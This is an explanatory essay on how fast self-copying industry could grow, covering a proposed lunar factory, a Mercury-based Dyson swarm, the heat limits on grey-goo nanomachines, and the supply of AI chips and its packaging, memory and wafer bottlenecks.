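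Metzger proposes a lunar outpost where astronauts would find and fix faults, while the young industry would supply them with oxygen, water and spare parts. At the International Space Station's cost per tonne, the 12 to 42 tonnes of factory equipment would cost $17–60 billion, which Metzger considers an overestimate because the equipment would not have to be safe for crews. A study he cites puts the cost of an ice-mining outpost for two to four people at $88 billion, so housing the repair crew could cost more than the factory. He still estimates that the whole project, which would last several decades, would take less than 30% of what the space station's partner nations spend on civil space programmes.

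The 2013 model allows for some failure. It retires most equipment after one generation, although much of it would still work and could replace newer machines that break. The modeled industry also makes far more solar cells than it needs. These margins help once there are many machines of each kind, but they don't protect the first refinery.

Lunar dust is a problem for both repair and manufacturing. It is sharp and clings to surfaces, and Apollo crews found that it clogged mechanisms and wore down their suits. Metzger and colleagues set aside 80 tonnes of construction equipment, more than ten times the mass of the first set of equipment landed, to build dust-free laboratories for making electronics. The excavators would still have to work in the dust, and the model has no separate figure for how fast their joints and bearings wear out.

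Labour could also limit growth, as in NASA's design. Operators on Earth can work around the signal delay of about 2.5 seconds by working in a virtual copy of the site while the robot on the Moon repeats their movements. But there could be up to 100,000 robots to control, so the plan depends on them becoming largely autonomous by the fifth generation.

### What engineers have tested

Oxygen production is the most advanced of these processes. NASA and its partners tested oxygen plants on Mauna Kea, a volcano in Hawaii, in 2008 and 2010. Some plants passed hot hydrogen over the soil to form water, which can be split into hydrogen and oxygen. Others used carbon to pull oxygen out of melted soil. Metzger and colleagues partly based their estimates of the mass, power and output of their chemical plants on these tests. Field tests of excavators also let them budget about 0.35 tonnes for digging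 machines, compared with 4.4 tonnes in NASA's seed.

In 2023 a NASA team in Houston heated simulated lunar soil with a laser in a vacuum chamber and released oxygen from it. A rover on Mars had already made small amounts of oxygen from the Martian atmosphere, which is an easier raw material than rock. A NASA drill designed to look for ice landed near the Moon's south pole in March 2025, but its lander fell on its side, and the drill moved as intended but could not dig. By the end of 2025, no machine had made oxygen, metal or a spare part from soil on the Moon.

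O'Neill's mass driver got as far as laboratory hardware. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that his institute had developed three prototypes.

Oxygen is a useful first product because it makes up most of the mass of rocket propellant, so making it on the Moon reduces what has to come from Earth. But making oxygen doesn't show that a refinery can make alloys good enough for another refinery. Metzger answers sceptics by proposing to begin with steps that pay for themselves, above all mining water for propellant, and to develop the harder processes on site. This limits the loss if he is wrong, but how long the harder processes would take is still a guess.

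### Taking Mercury apart

Metzger and colleagues imagine that space industry could keep tripling every year after it becomes self-sufficient, and so use a million times as much energy as the United States within about 23 years. All the sunlight that falls on the Moon supplies only about 4,000 times US energy use, so most of this growth would have to happen elsewhere, and they suggest that the industry would move to the asteroid belt.

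In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) ask whether a civilisation could send probes to other galaxies. This would take an enormous amount of energy, which they propose to get from a Dyson swarm, a cloud of separate collectors around the Sun that together capture most of its light. Mercury would supply the metal, and the first collectors would power the mining of metal for later ones.

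The calculation rests on five assumptions:

- The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
- One third of the sunlight that collectors receive reaches the mining operation as usable energy.
- One tenth of that energy lifts material off the planet, at about 9 megajoules per kilogram. The rest goes into processing or is lost.
- Half of the material is suitable for collectors.
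- Turning it into collectors and placing them in orbit takes five years.

At Mercury's distance from the Sun, a square kilometre receives about 9.2 gigawatts of sunlight. A third of that is 3.1 gigawatts, and a tenth of that power can lift 34 kilograms of material a second, or about 1.1 million tonnes a year. The planned collectors weigh 3.92 kilograms per square metre, so half of the material lifted in a year is enough for about 137 square kilometres of them. In five years, the first square kilometre of collectors can power the lifting of enough material for about 680 more.

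The complete swarm has an area of 42 million billion square kilometres. If the swarm's area grows 680-fold every five years, it reaches that size in slightly under six rounds, or 29 years. Armstrong and Sandberg's fuller calculation gives 31 years and 85 days, with most of the planet dismantled in the last four years.

Energy hardly limits this schedule at first. In less than three days, a collector delivers enough energy to lift the material for its own replacement, but the factories then take five years to process that material. Doubling the efficiency would save only two or three years. If processing took one year instead of five, the swarm would be finished in about eight years.

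The account also leaves out the factories. With chemical plants as productive as O'Neill's, handling the first year's 1.1 million tonnes would take about 27,000 tonnes of plant, compared with about 4,000 tonnes for the first square kilometre of collectors. The factories would also have to multiply 680-fold every five years, doubling about every six months. That is slower than O'Neill's doubling time of 90 days but almost four times as fast as NASA's of two calendar years. At NASA's pace, the 55 doublings would take 110 years.

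Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) describes a common claim that Dyson swarms will follow within a few years of automated AI research, and calls for harder thinking about what building one would take. In Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule, a single round takes longer than that. A swarm that soon would require factories that copy themselves in weeks, and no study of space industry discussed here includes a design for one.

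Energy becomes a limit near the end because too much of it is concentrated in one place. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a critique of the plan, points out that the planet must radiate away any heat the work produces. A surface of area A at temperature T radiates at most σAT⁴, where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. If the Sun's whole output turned into heat on Mercury, the surface would reach about 97,000 kelvin. The most heat-resistant material known melts at around 4,000 kelvin, and iron and rock melt near 2,000 kelvin.

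Suppose lifting each kilogram produces as much heat as useful work. The job would then take more than 50 years with the surface kept at 4,000 kelvin, and about 850 years at 2,000 kelvin. In Armstrong and Sandberg's scenario, only a tenth of the energy goes into lifting. If all the rest became heat on the planet, the job would take nine times as long in both cases.

Thinner collectors are the best way around the heat limit. The figure of 3.92 kilograms per square metre comes from dividing half of Mercury's mass by the area of the swarm, and corresponds to iron half a millimetre thick. Armstrong and Sandberg think a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, stiffened by struts, is more likely. The film alone would require lifting only about 0.2% of the planet. With a surface at 2,000 kelvin, lifting that much would take about three years under the critique's heat assumption, or 25 years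 if nine tenths of the energy became heat. Struts would add to both times. Heat therefore rules out dismantling all of Mercury in 31 years, but not capturing most of the Sun's light on a similar schedule.

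## Could self-copying nanomachines consume the living world?

Waste heat also limits the most feared kind of replicator, the self-copying nanomachine. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed "assemblers", machines smaller than a living cell that would build things, including more assemblers, by joining molecules in a programmed order. He warned that tough versions able to survive outdoors using whatever material they found could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". People came to call this scenario grey goo.

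Drexler's arithmetic, which Freitas and Merkle reprint, starts from a machine of one billion atoms. That leaves a wide margin, since the arms, tape reader and simple computer need fewer than 150 million. If the machine placed a million atoms a second, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. After 36 doublings, which would take ten hours, there would be more than 68 billion machines. In less than a day, they would together weigh a ton.

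A billion carbon atoms weigh about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms. If nothing runs short, the doublings continue like this:

| Total mass of machines | Doublings | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One tonne | 66 | 18 hours |
| All living matter (about 5 trillion tonnes) | 108 | 30 hours |
| The Earth | 138 | 38 hours |
| The Sun | 157 | 44 hours |

The computer magazine COMPUTE! (1987) told its readers that self-copying nanomachines would outweigh the solar system after a couple of days. The multiplication is right, but the machines would run out of materials or energy long before then.

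### Food, elements and distance

Freitas (2000) made the first detailed attempt to work out which resources would run out, in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*. ("Ecophagy" means eating the environment.) He assumed the machines would be made mostly of carbon in a diamond-like form. Such machines would have little use for rock, which is only 0.03% carbon and contains almost no usable energy. Living matter is about 23% carbon and also serves as fuel. Freitas estimated that living things contain 1.1 trillion tonnes of carbon, which implies about 5 trillion tonnes of living matter.

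His smallest plausible replicator has 70 million atoms and copies itself in about 100 seconds. Under the NASA study's "fast exponential" growth, the population would grow from one machine to 1.1 trillion tonnes in a little over two hours. With ordinary doubling, it would take three hours.

The machines would also have to reach the biomass they consume. They would need about a month to spread around the world from one place on a wind of 10 metres a second. Released from 10,000 evenly spaced sites, they would need six hours, and from a million sites, 40 minutes. Distance would hardly slow a well-prepared attack, although it would slow an accident a great deal.

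Scarce elements are a problem here for the same reason as on the Moon. The nanomachine parts that Freitas examined contain about 4–8% sulphur, while the human body, which he uses as a stand-in for living matter, contains 0.2%. A kilogram of machines would need the sulphur from 19 to 41 kilograms of living matter, so copying could take up to 41 times as long. Sulphur would also limit the total mass of machines. If they were 8% sulphur, all living matter would yield only 2.5% of its weight in machines, unless they collected more sulphur from the soil. But one of the parts is 91% carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, and a designer could probably replace most of the remaining elements. NASA's team shortened its list of elements in the same way.

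Oxygen would not run short, because burning a mass of sugar equal to all living matter would use only 0.5% of the oxygen in the air. Energy would also be plentiful at first. Freitas estimates that the living matter on a typical square metre of land could release about 100 megajoules (MJ), roughly ten times the energy in the sunlight that falls there on a clear day.

### The heat limit

Using that energy produces heat, and Freitas considered this the most restrictive limit. Drexler had estimated that making a kilogram of diamond-like product would release about 100 MJ if its designers made no special effort to save energy. Freitas's main estimate follows in three steps:

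1. Multiplying 100 MJ by 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of living matter gives 5 × 10²³ joules.
2. The Earth must radiate this heat into space on top of the 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts it receives from the Sun. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, as it does on Mercury. Freitas's simplified Earth has no clouds or greenhouse gases and an average temperature of 8°C. Warming it by 4°C lets it radiate about 10¹⁶ watts more, which is over 500 times humanity's energy use.
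3. Dividing 5 × 10²³ joules by 10¹⁶ watts gives 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months.

Freitas chose 4°C because he thought climate scientists would notice that much warming at once. Replicators that finish sooner release the same heat in less time, so the surface has to get hotter to radiate it away. His formula gives these times for consuming all living matter, at three levels of energy use:

| Average surface temperature | 100 MJ/kg | 10 MJ/kg | 0.1 MJ/kg |
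|---|---|---|---|
| 12°C | 20 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
| 27°C | 3.7 months | 11 days | 2.7 hours |
| 47°C | 7 weeks | 5 days | 70 minutes |
| 100°C | 16 days | 38 hours | 23 minutes |

At 100°C water boils, and the machines can no longer break down living matter in solution. Their heat would make them easy to detect well before that point. If they consumed 10 kilograms of living matter per square metre in one day, the ground would give off about 12 kilowatts per square metre, more than ten times the strongest sunlight. Freitas therefore recommended that infrared satellites continuously monitor the whole surface of the Earth.

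Heat would replace copying speed as the limit on growth early on. If the machines copy themselves every 100 seconds and the surface must stay below 27°C, they reach the heat limit at a total mass of 50 million tonnes, or 0.001% of all living matter. Growth is linear from then on, and Freitas allows about seven months for the last 17 doublings. But he assigns the energy for all living matter to the final doubling, then allows the same amount of time again for the earlier ones. Counting the energy once gives the 3.7 months in the table.

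The total of 5 × 10²³ joules is also too high. Drexler's 100 MJ applies to a kilogram of finished product, and less than a quarter of living matter could become product. Correcting for this lowers the total to 1.2 × 10²³ joules, close to the 10²³ joules that Freitas says burning all living matter would release, and shortens the time from 20 months to four or five. But Freitas spreads the heat over the whole planet, although by his figures nearly all living matter is on land. If none of the heat reached the oceans, land warmed by 4°C would shed only 30% as much extra heat as the whole planet warmed by the same amount, and the process would take about 15 months. His estimate is therefore reasonable for machines that waste as much energy as he assumed.

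### Two objections from 2000

Within weeks, readers on two internet mailing lists had found the weak points. The programmer Hal Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, thought the 20-month case made no sense. Replicators would need to work that slowly only to avoid detection, and people would notice a missing city without measuring any heat. An even slower pace would not help much, because plants grow back. Freitas estimated that replicators would have to remove between 0.4% and 10% of living matter a year just to stay ahead of regrowth.

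Finney also objected to the figure of 100 MJ per kilogram, arguing that a designer who wanted to avoid detection would try to save energy and that plants use only 38 MJ per kilogram of carbon they fix. At 10 MJ per kilogram, Freitas's estimate of seven months falls to about three weeks, or to 11 days if the energy is counted only once. Drexler thought 0.1 MJ per kilogram might be possible in theory, though Freitas knew of no design that could achieve it.

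Freitas had already answered part of this. He expected early nanomachines to be wasteful, especially if they had to digest every kind of living thing. Finney pointed out that the proposed defence would need more advanced technology. It would use 10²¹ tiny robots to enter every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year and look for intruders. The robots would fill only about 1,000 cubic metres and use 10 gigawatts, so materials and energy would be no obstacle. But anyone who could build them could presumably also build replicators more efficient than a plant.

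Peter McCluskey (2000), in *New paper on Grey Goo problem*, made the more damaging point that killing a living thing takes far less energy than turning it into machines. He imagined replicators that convert 10% of the nearby living matter into copies and store the rest in a "stomach", which would let them spread about ten times as fast for the same heat output. He argued that the relevant limit is the energy needed to build a machine that can kill a given mass of living things, plus the energy needed to kill them. He also suggested that replicators could carry heat away from the front where they were feeding.

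Freitas's own numbers strengthen the first of these objections. In a section on deliberate attacks, he calculates that five trillion microscopic robots, weighing 0.06% as much as the victim, could kill a person in one second by drilling through tissue. If the same ratio held for all living matter, an attacker would need 3 billion tonnes of robots. At 100 MJ per kilogram, building them would release 3 × 10²⁰ joules, which a world warmed by 4°C could radiate away in under nine hours. A ratio calculated for people is only a rough guide to other organisms, such as trees, but it would have to be too low by a factor of hundreds for the heat to give months of warning.

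In another of Freitas's cases, airborne replicators avoid the heat limit because their energy comes from sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway. They would take carbon from the air, and he estimates that they could copy themselves in about 46 minutes. Once there were enough of them to block the Sun, they would shade one another and their growth would become linear. If they spread instantly, they would reach that point two days after the first machine started, and three and a half hours after they began blocking 1% of the sunlight. Sensitive dust counters might detect them earlier. Freitas proposes to catch them with 88,000 tonnes of flying robots carrying fine nets, but one sweep of the atmosphere would take 24 hours.

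His calculation still supports the narrower conclusion that machines using 100 MJ per kilogram cannot turn the living world into copies of themselves in hours or days, however fast each one copies itself. If they tried, their waste heat would cook the biomass they feed on and make them conspicuous. The heat limit does not set a minimum time for killing the living world, and it does not show that anybody could stop the machines after noticing them. McCluskey gave AIDS, wildfires and military invasions as examples of threats that people have often noticed early and still failed to contain.

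### How bacteria compare

Bacteria are microscopic replicators that already live in nature. *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, doubles in 20 minutes in a rich broth. Its dry weight is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ kilograms, so if it kept doubling at that rate, as in Drexler's calculation, the descendants of one cell would outweigh all living matter in 35 hours. This never happens because the bacteria run out of food. Each kind can digest only certain things and needs a suitable temperature and acidity.

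Scarce energy can greatly slow replication. *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?* estimates that bacteria deep in the ocean crust, which live on traces of dissolved hydrogen, take between one and 100 years to double. Their chemistry could run much faster if they had more energy.

Well-fed bacteria face a different limit, which is how fast they can make proteins. Cells make proteins with ribosomes, molecular machines that follow genetic instructions to join amino acids one at a time. A ribosome's own proteins contain about 7,400 amino acids, and the fastest known ribosomes add about 20 a second. A ribosome therefore needs at least 370 seconds to make the proteins for another ribosome. The fastest-growing bacterium known doubles in about 600 seconds, so it has little room to speed up without faster ribosomes.

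This comparison casts doubt on Drexler's copying time. A building block of protein has 10 to 30 atoms, so a ribosome places 200 to 600 atoms a second, while Drexler's assembler would place a million. He supported his figure with enzymes that process almost a million molecules a second, but those enzymes repeat one simple reaction and follow no instructions. At a ribosome's speed, a single arm would take between three weeks and two months to assemble a billion atoms. Bacteria copy themselves much faster because thousands of ribosomes work at once. A nanomachine could also have more arms, but it would then have to copy the extra arms as well.

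Measurements of bacteria support Finney on energy. *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?* reports that single-celled organisms typically build about 0.1 milligrams of new material per joule, which is 10 MJ per kilogram. *Statistical physics of self-replication* (England, 2013) uses heat measurements for *E. coli* that work out to about 5 MJ per kilogram of dry weight. Living replicators already reach 10 MJ per kilogram, although bacteria in broth get many of their building blocks ready-made and make protein rather than diamond.

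The physicist Jeremy England wanted to know how much lower the heat could go. Hardly any process is strictly impossible to reverse, but most reversals are absurdly unlikely. The more unlikely the reversal, the more entropy (roughly, disorder) the forward process must create, usually by releasing heat. For a simple replicator that copies itself at rate g and turns back into its ingredients at rate δ, England's rule is

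Δs ≥ ln(g/δ)

where Δs is the entropy created per copy, in natural units.

For *E. coli*, England needed the probability that a new cell would fall apart into the food it came from. He reasoned that this is even less likely than all 1.6 billion of the cell's peptide bonds (the links in its proteins) breaking by themselves, when a single bond lasts about 600 years in water. This gave a minimum of 42 units of heat per bond, where one unit is the typical energy of random molecular motion. A growing cell releases 220 units per bond, less than six times the minimum. This ratio depends on how one models the cell falling apart, and England's 2012 preprint had put it below three.

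England notes that even if *E. coli* is near this limit, thermodynamics might allow it to grow dramatically faster while releasing the same heat. The speed of its chemical reactions restricts its growth much more than thermodynamics does.

Physicists also disagree about what the rule means. David Ruelle (2015), in *Biology and nonequilibrium*, derived England's underlying relation in a different way and judged that it rests on serious physical ideas. Artemy Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, uses the same general theory but denies that the theory links heat to real rates of growth and death. The rule concerns a cell that turns back into its exact ingredients, but bacteria that die leave waste products instead. About one in 2,000 bacteria dies per generation. With that death rate, the formula requires only 7.6 units of heat for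 a whole cell, around 50 billion times less than the cell releases. The figure of "less than six times" is therefore poor evidence that an artificial replicator could not release much less heat than a bacterium.

### Factories that cannot forage

All these calculations assume that the machines can be built. Drexler disagreed about this with Richard Smalley, a chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules. Smalley argued that mechanical fingers made of atoms would be too thick to handle single atoms in tight spaces, and that the atoms would stick to them. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes already assemble molecules without them. Their final exchange appeared in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003.

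Resource accounting cannot settle that dispute, because a machine could meet every limit on heat and materials and still be impossible to build. Bacteria prove that molecular machines can copy themselves in water using proteins, but not that diamond-like machines could copy themselves, much less digest a forest.

By 2004 Drexler no longer thought that nanotechnology needed free-living replicators. In *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004), which Freitas quotes at length in *Molecular Manufacturing* (2006), Chris Phoenix and Drexler propose "nanofactories", in which the tiny machines are parts of a larger factory and cannot move about, live on natural resources or mutate. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* describes one with production modules that each contain several thousand molecular fabricators, and argues that such a factory could build another.

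Nanofactories could therefore still multiply exponentially, but they would have much lower closure than grey goo because people would supply their materials and power. Cutting off those supplies would stop them, much as withholding salt would stop Ellery's lunar machines. Their growth would be subject to the same limits as the growth of other industries.

A free-living replicator needs much more. According to the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which studied the risks of such manufacturing, grey goo would have to combine five abilities in one tiny package: moving around, protecting itself from chemicals and ultraviolet light, carrying its own blueprints and computers, digesting whatever it found, and building copies. A fabricator taken out of a nanofactory has only the last of these. The Center concluded that nobody would create grey goo by accident while developing nanofactories,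 but that the laws of physics do not seem to rule out building it on purpose.

Phoenix and Drexler accept that someone might be able to build a self-copying nanomachine that could consume the living world, but they think it would be very difficult and there would be little incentive to do it. They consider new weapons a greater danger because those would be easier to build and would attract more money. They still want a ban on anything resembling a dangerous self-copying nanomachine. Freitas had already called for a moratorium on free-living replicators in 2000. He concedes that a ban would not stop everyone, so he would add monitoring and prepare defences in advance.

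## How fast can the supply of AI chips grow?

In 2024 Epoch AI did the same kind of accounting for AI that the NASA team had done for its lunar factory. The computing used to train the largest AI models had been growing about fourfold a year, and the researchers asked whether that growth could continue until 2030. For each of four inputs, they estimated the largest training run that the supply would allow. They measured the size of a run in operations, each a single multiplication or addition. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train.

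| Limit | Largest run possible by 2030 (operations) |
|---|---|
| Electricity, at one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Electricity, across many US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency (delays in steps that must follow one another) | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

If fourfold growth continued, the largest training run in 2030 would take about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4. Epoch judged that such a run would probably be feasible. It expected electricity to run short first and chips second.

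Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at its rated 8-bit speed. Twenty million of them, running at a third of that speed for six months, would perform about 2 × 10²⁹ operations. No single developer is likely to get all the world's chips. The study assumed that one developer would get about 20%, so the world would need the equivalent of 100 million H100s.

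Whether factories could make that many depended mostly on advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory dies into one AI chip. The Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes nearly all leading AI chips, uses a packaging process called CoWoS. In 2024 it planned to expand CoWoS by 60% a year through 2026, and Epoch assumed that production of AI chips would grow by 30–100% a year. Packaging has since grown near the top of that range:

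| End of year | Wafers a month, as planned in 2024 | Wafers a month, later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 33,000–35,000 | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | about 54,000 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 | about 87,000 | about 130,000 |

The later estimates for 2024 and 2025 come from Epoch AI. The one for 2026 comes from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), a newsletter item that relays a Taiwanese report. TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so all of these are outside estimates.

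Sales are ahead of schedule too. By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents (each equal to the computing capacity of one H100 at its rated 8-bit speed). If sales keep growing at their current rate, the total will pass 100 million in the second half of 2027.

TSMC's most advanced logic chips were also in short supply by September 2026. The study had assumed that logic wafers, the silicon discs on which processors are made, would be plentiful, because two million H100s would use only about 5% of TSMC's capacity for that generation of circuits.

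### From wafer to working chip

Production starts with the logic wafer. TSMC prints the circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, and cuts the wafer into dies. According to Epoch AI, this happens about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships.

Meanwhile, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly. The stacks have to be ready when packaging begins, about eight weeks before shipment. TSMC then places the processor and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections between them.

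The chip still has to go into a server and a data centre. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months for installation in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year. Sellers sometimes book a sale before the data centre receives the chip, so Epoch allows one or two quarters between sale and use. The whole process from logic wafer to working chip takes about seven to ten months.

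Because of this delay, the chips starting work today left the wafer factory when the industry was selling about half as much computing capacity as it does now, but a fixed delay doesn't reduce the growth rate.

Adding factory capacity takes longer than making a chip. Packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, according to *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026). The factory then needs trained staff and machines from many other suppliers. The wait for lithography machines is so long that customers are already trying to place orders for 2030, according to *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* (Shilov, 2026).

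### Finding the bottleneck

In 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, by Epoch AI's estimate, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. If they had bought all the remaining packaging, they could have made at most about 11% more chips. They could have obtained eight times as many logic wafers by outbidding the makers of phones and computers, but this would not have raised that limit, because each AI chip also needs packaging and memory.

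AI's high share of high-bandwidth memory use doesn't prove a shortage, because memory makers produce it almost entirely for AI, and AI companies would use nearly all of it even in a glut. Buyers' behavior is better evidence. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that all three memory makers had effectively sold out, and that customers had reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and even its lithography machines. Customers would be unlikely to make such offers if memory were plentiful.

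Packaging was the main constraint on AI chip supply in late 2024 and early 2025. As TSMC expanded packaging capacity, the four designers' share of it fell to 80–85%, and memory became the main constraint. US export controls had cut off Chinese buyers, but newer chips carry much more memory, and by the second half of 2025 the four designers were using nearly all of the supply. Their spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

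Memory makers expanded supply for AI chips partly by converting production lines that had made ordinary memory. This is quicker than building new factories, but it leaves less memory for other buyers. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) notes that AI demand pushed up prices for phones, cars and games consoles in 2025.

In late 2026, all the main inputs to AI chips are scarce. In May, Epoch AI expected the memory shortage to last through 2027. In July, TSMC's chief executive called packaging "extremely tight", according to Wang (2026) in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* suggests that the company could charge much more for packaging. In September, Chen (2026) found in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that TSMC's two most advanced logic processes were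 also in short supply. It is hard to say which input is scarcest, because some of this evidence comes from unnamed industry sources and buyers who fear a shortage may order more than they need.

AI used only 12% of the logic chips made at 5 to 3 nanometres in 2025, yet these chips quickly became scarce. One reason is that Nvidia's next chips, called Rubin, move to 3 nanometres, where AI companies compete with Apple for a smaller pool of wafers.

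AI's share of advanced logic can't rise forever either. Suppose the four designers' use of advanced wafers grows about 1.9-fold a year, as packaging capacity has, while total output of those wafers grows by 5–20% a year, as Epoch AI's 2024 study assumed. The designers would then need every advanced wafer in the world after four or five years, around 2029 or 2030. After that, growth in the computing power they produce would be limited by how fast new wafer factories were built and how much more computing they could get out of each wafer.

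New wafer factories need more lithography machines. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that ASML's planned capacity to build them will not fully meet demand in either year. Gore-Langton's *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (2026) reports that ASML had planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028, and is now looking for ways to add more.

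New machines join a fleet that is already large, so even making 30% more of them a year doesn't produce 30% more wafers. 2ooks' *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, a set of notes on an interview with the chip analyst Dylan Patel, puts ASML's output at about 70 EUV machines a year and the world's total at around 700 by 2030. These figures are second-hand, and ASML's own plans now look more ambitious. By either set of figures, the fleet grows by roughly 15–30% a year, far more slowly than sales of AI chips.

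### Sales and the installed stock

The computing capacity of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Epoch AI's January 2026 estimate of a seven-month doubling time came from a single trend fitted to all sales since 2022, including 2023, when growth was roughly sixfold after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Rubin chips appear in Nvidia's sales.

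Part of this growth comes from making more chips and part from making better ones. If packaging capacity grew about 1.9-fold a year and computing capacity 2.5-fold, each packaged wafer must have provided about a third more computing every year. TSMC reportedly plans to package 260,000 wafers a month by 2028. If that means the end of 2028, its packaging capacity would grow about 41% a year from now. With the same yearly improvement per wafer, sales of computing capacity would double every 13 months instead of every nine. A slowdown is far from certain, though, because TSMC beat its 2024 plan by about half and chip designers can turn to other packaging companies, such as Intel and Amkor.

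The stock of AI chips can grow at a different rate from annual sales. The 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were three times the total a year earlier, so about 13 million of them were sold in 2025 alone. If annual sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026, they will add 33 million and bring the total to 53 million, 2.7 times the total at the end of 2025. If sales grow 2.5-fold again in 2027, the total will grow 2.6-fold. The longer sales grow at a steady rate, the closer the growth of the stock comes to that rate.

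The stock of AI chips can also keep growing when annual sales stop growing. If companies sold 13 million H100-equivalents every year from 2025 on, the stock would grow by two thirds in 2026 and by 40% in 2027. Someone who looks only at the stock will therefore be late to notice a slump in chip production.

Not all of these chips are running. If chips enter use one quarter after they are sold, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. If they take two quarters, the figure is about 12 million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* also does not account for retired chips, but so many of the chips are new that this makes little difference.

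Estimates of growth in chip supply depend heavily on the unit used. H100-equivalents measure a chip's rated peak speed, but many tasks depend at least as much on how fast memory can deliver data. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while rated computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Counting H100-equivalents therefore greatly understates growth for that kind of work.

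### How long can the leading developers outgrow the rest?

The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about threefold a year, slower than the fourfold annual growth in training compute that the 2024 study considered. The leading developers have made up the difference by taking a larger share of the chips. OpenAI's computing capacity grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of the AI computing capacity in operation, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's newsletter.

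Suppose two companies start with 20% and grow fourfold a year while the world grows threefold. After t years, their share is

20% × (4/3)ᵗ

The two companies' share of the world's stock grows by a factor of 4/3 each year, so it doubles every ln 2 / ln(4/3) = 2.4 years. At that rate, it would rise from 20% to 40% after 2.4 years and 80% after 4.8. After 5.6 years the companies would have the whole stock, and from then on their holdings could not grow faster than the world's stock.

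The result depends heavily on the gap between the two growth rates. If the world's stock grew 2.5-fold a year, as it eventually would if sales kept growing at their current rate, the two companies would hold 40% of it in a year and a half and 80% in about three years. With more competitors, the limit would also be reached sooner. Epoch estimates that the five developers with the most computing capacity had somewhat less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. If they had 45% and all grew a third faster than the world, they would hold the entire stock in under three years.

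In practice they would have to slow down before that. Google alone owned about a quarter of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. It uses many of them for its own services or rents them to cloud customers, and Meta uses many of its chips to choose posts and advertisements. Some owners will give up their chips at the right price. In 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI agreed to rent Anthropic part of one data centre and all of another, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, for up to $15 billion a year. The deal greatly increased Anthropic's capacity without adding to the world's supply of chips.

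### What it would cost to keep going

Once the leading developers run out of existing chips to take over, their chip supply can grow fourfold a year only if the world's does. Total spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of gross world product. The largest cloud companies account for most of it. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts their spending at nearly $700 billion for 2026, part of which pays for leases and power contracts for later years.

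Growth in computing capacity sold is roughly the growth in spending multiplied by the improvement in what a dollar buys. AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, and the cloud companies' capital spending has been growing by about 70% a year. Together, these rates give about 2.2-fold annual growth in capacity (1.7 × 1.3). Fourfold growth would require spending to roughly triple every year (4/1.3). Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach about $29 trillion in 2030, close to the entire output of the US economy today.

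Even the current trend would be hard to keep up. At the same rate of improvement, 2.5-fold annual growth would raise spending from $1 trillion in 2027 to about $7 trillion in 2030. Cheaper chips could reduce the bill. In Epoch AI's sales data, Nvidia's B200 costs its buyers about $14,600 per H100-equivalent, while Google pays its suppliers about $4,400 per H100-equivalent for its own chip, the TPU v6e. Much of that gap is probably Nvidia's profit. A developer that avoids paying that profit can buy more chips with the same money, but still needs memory, packaging and wafers from the same few factories.

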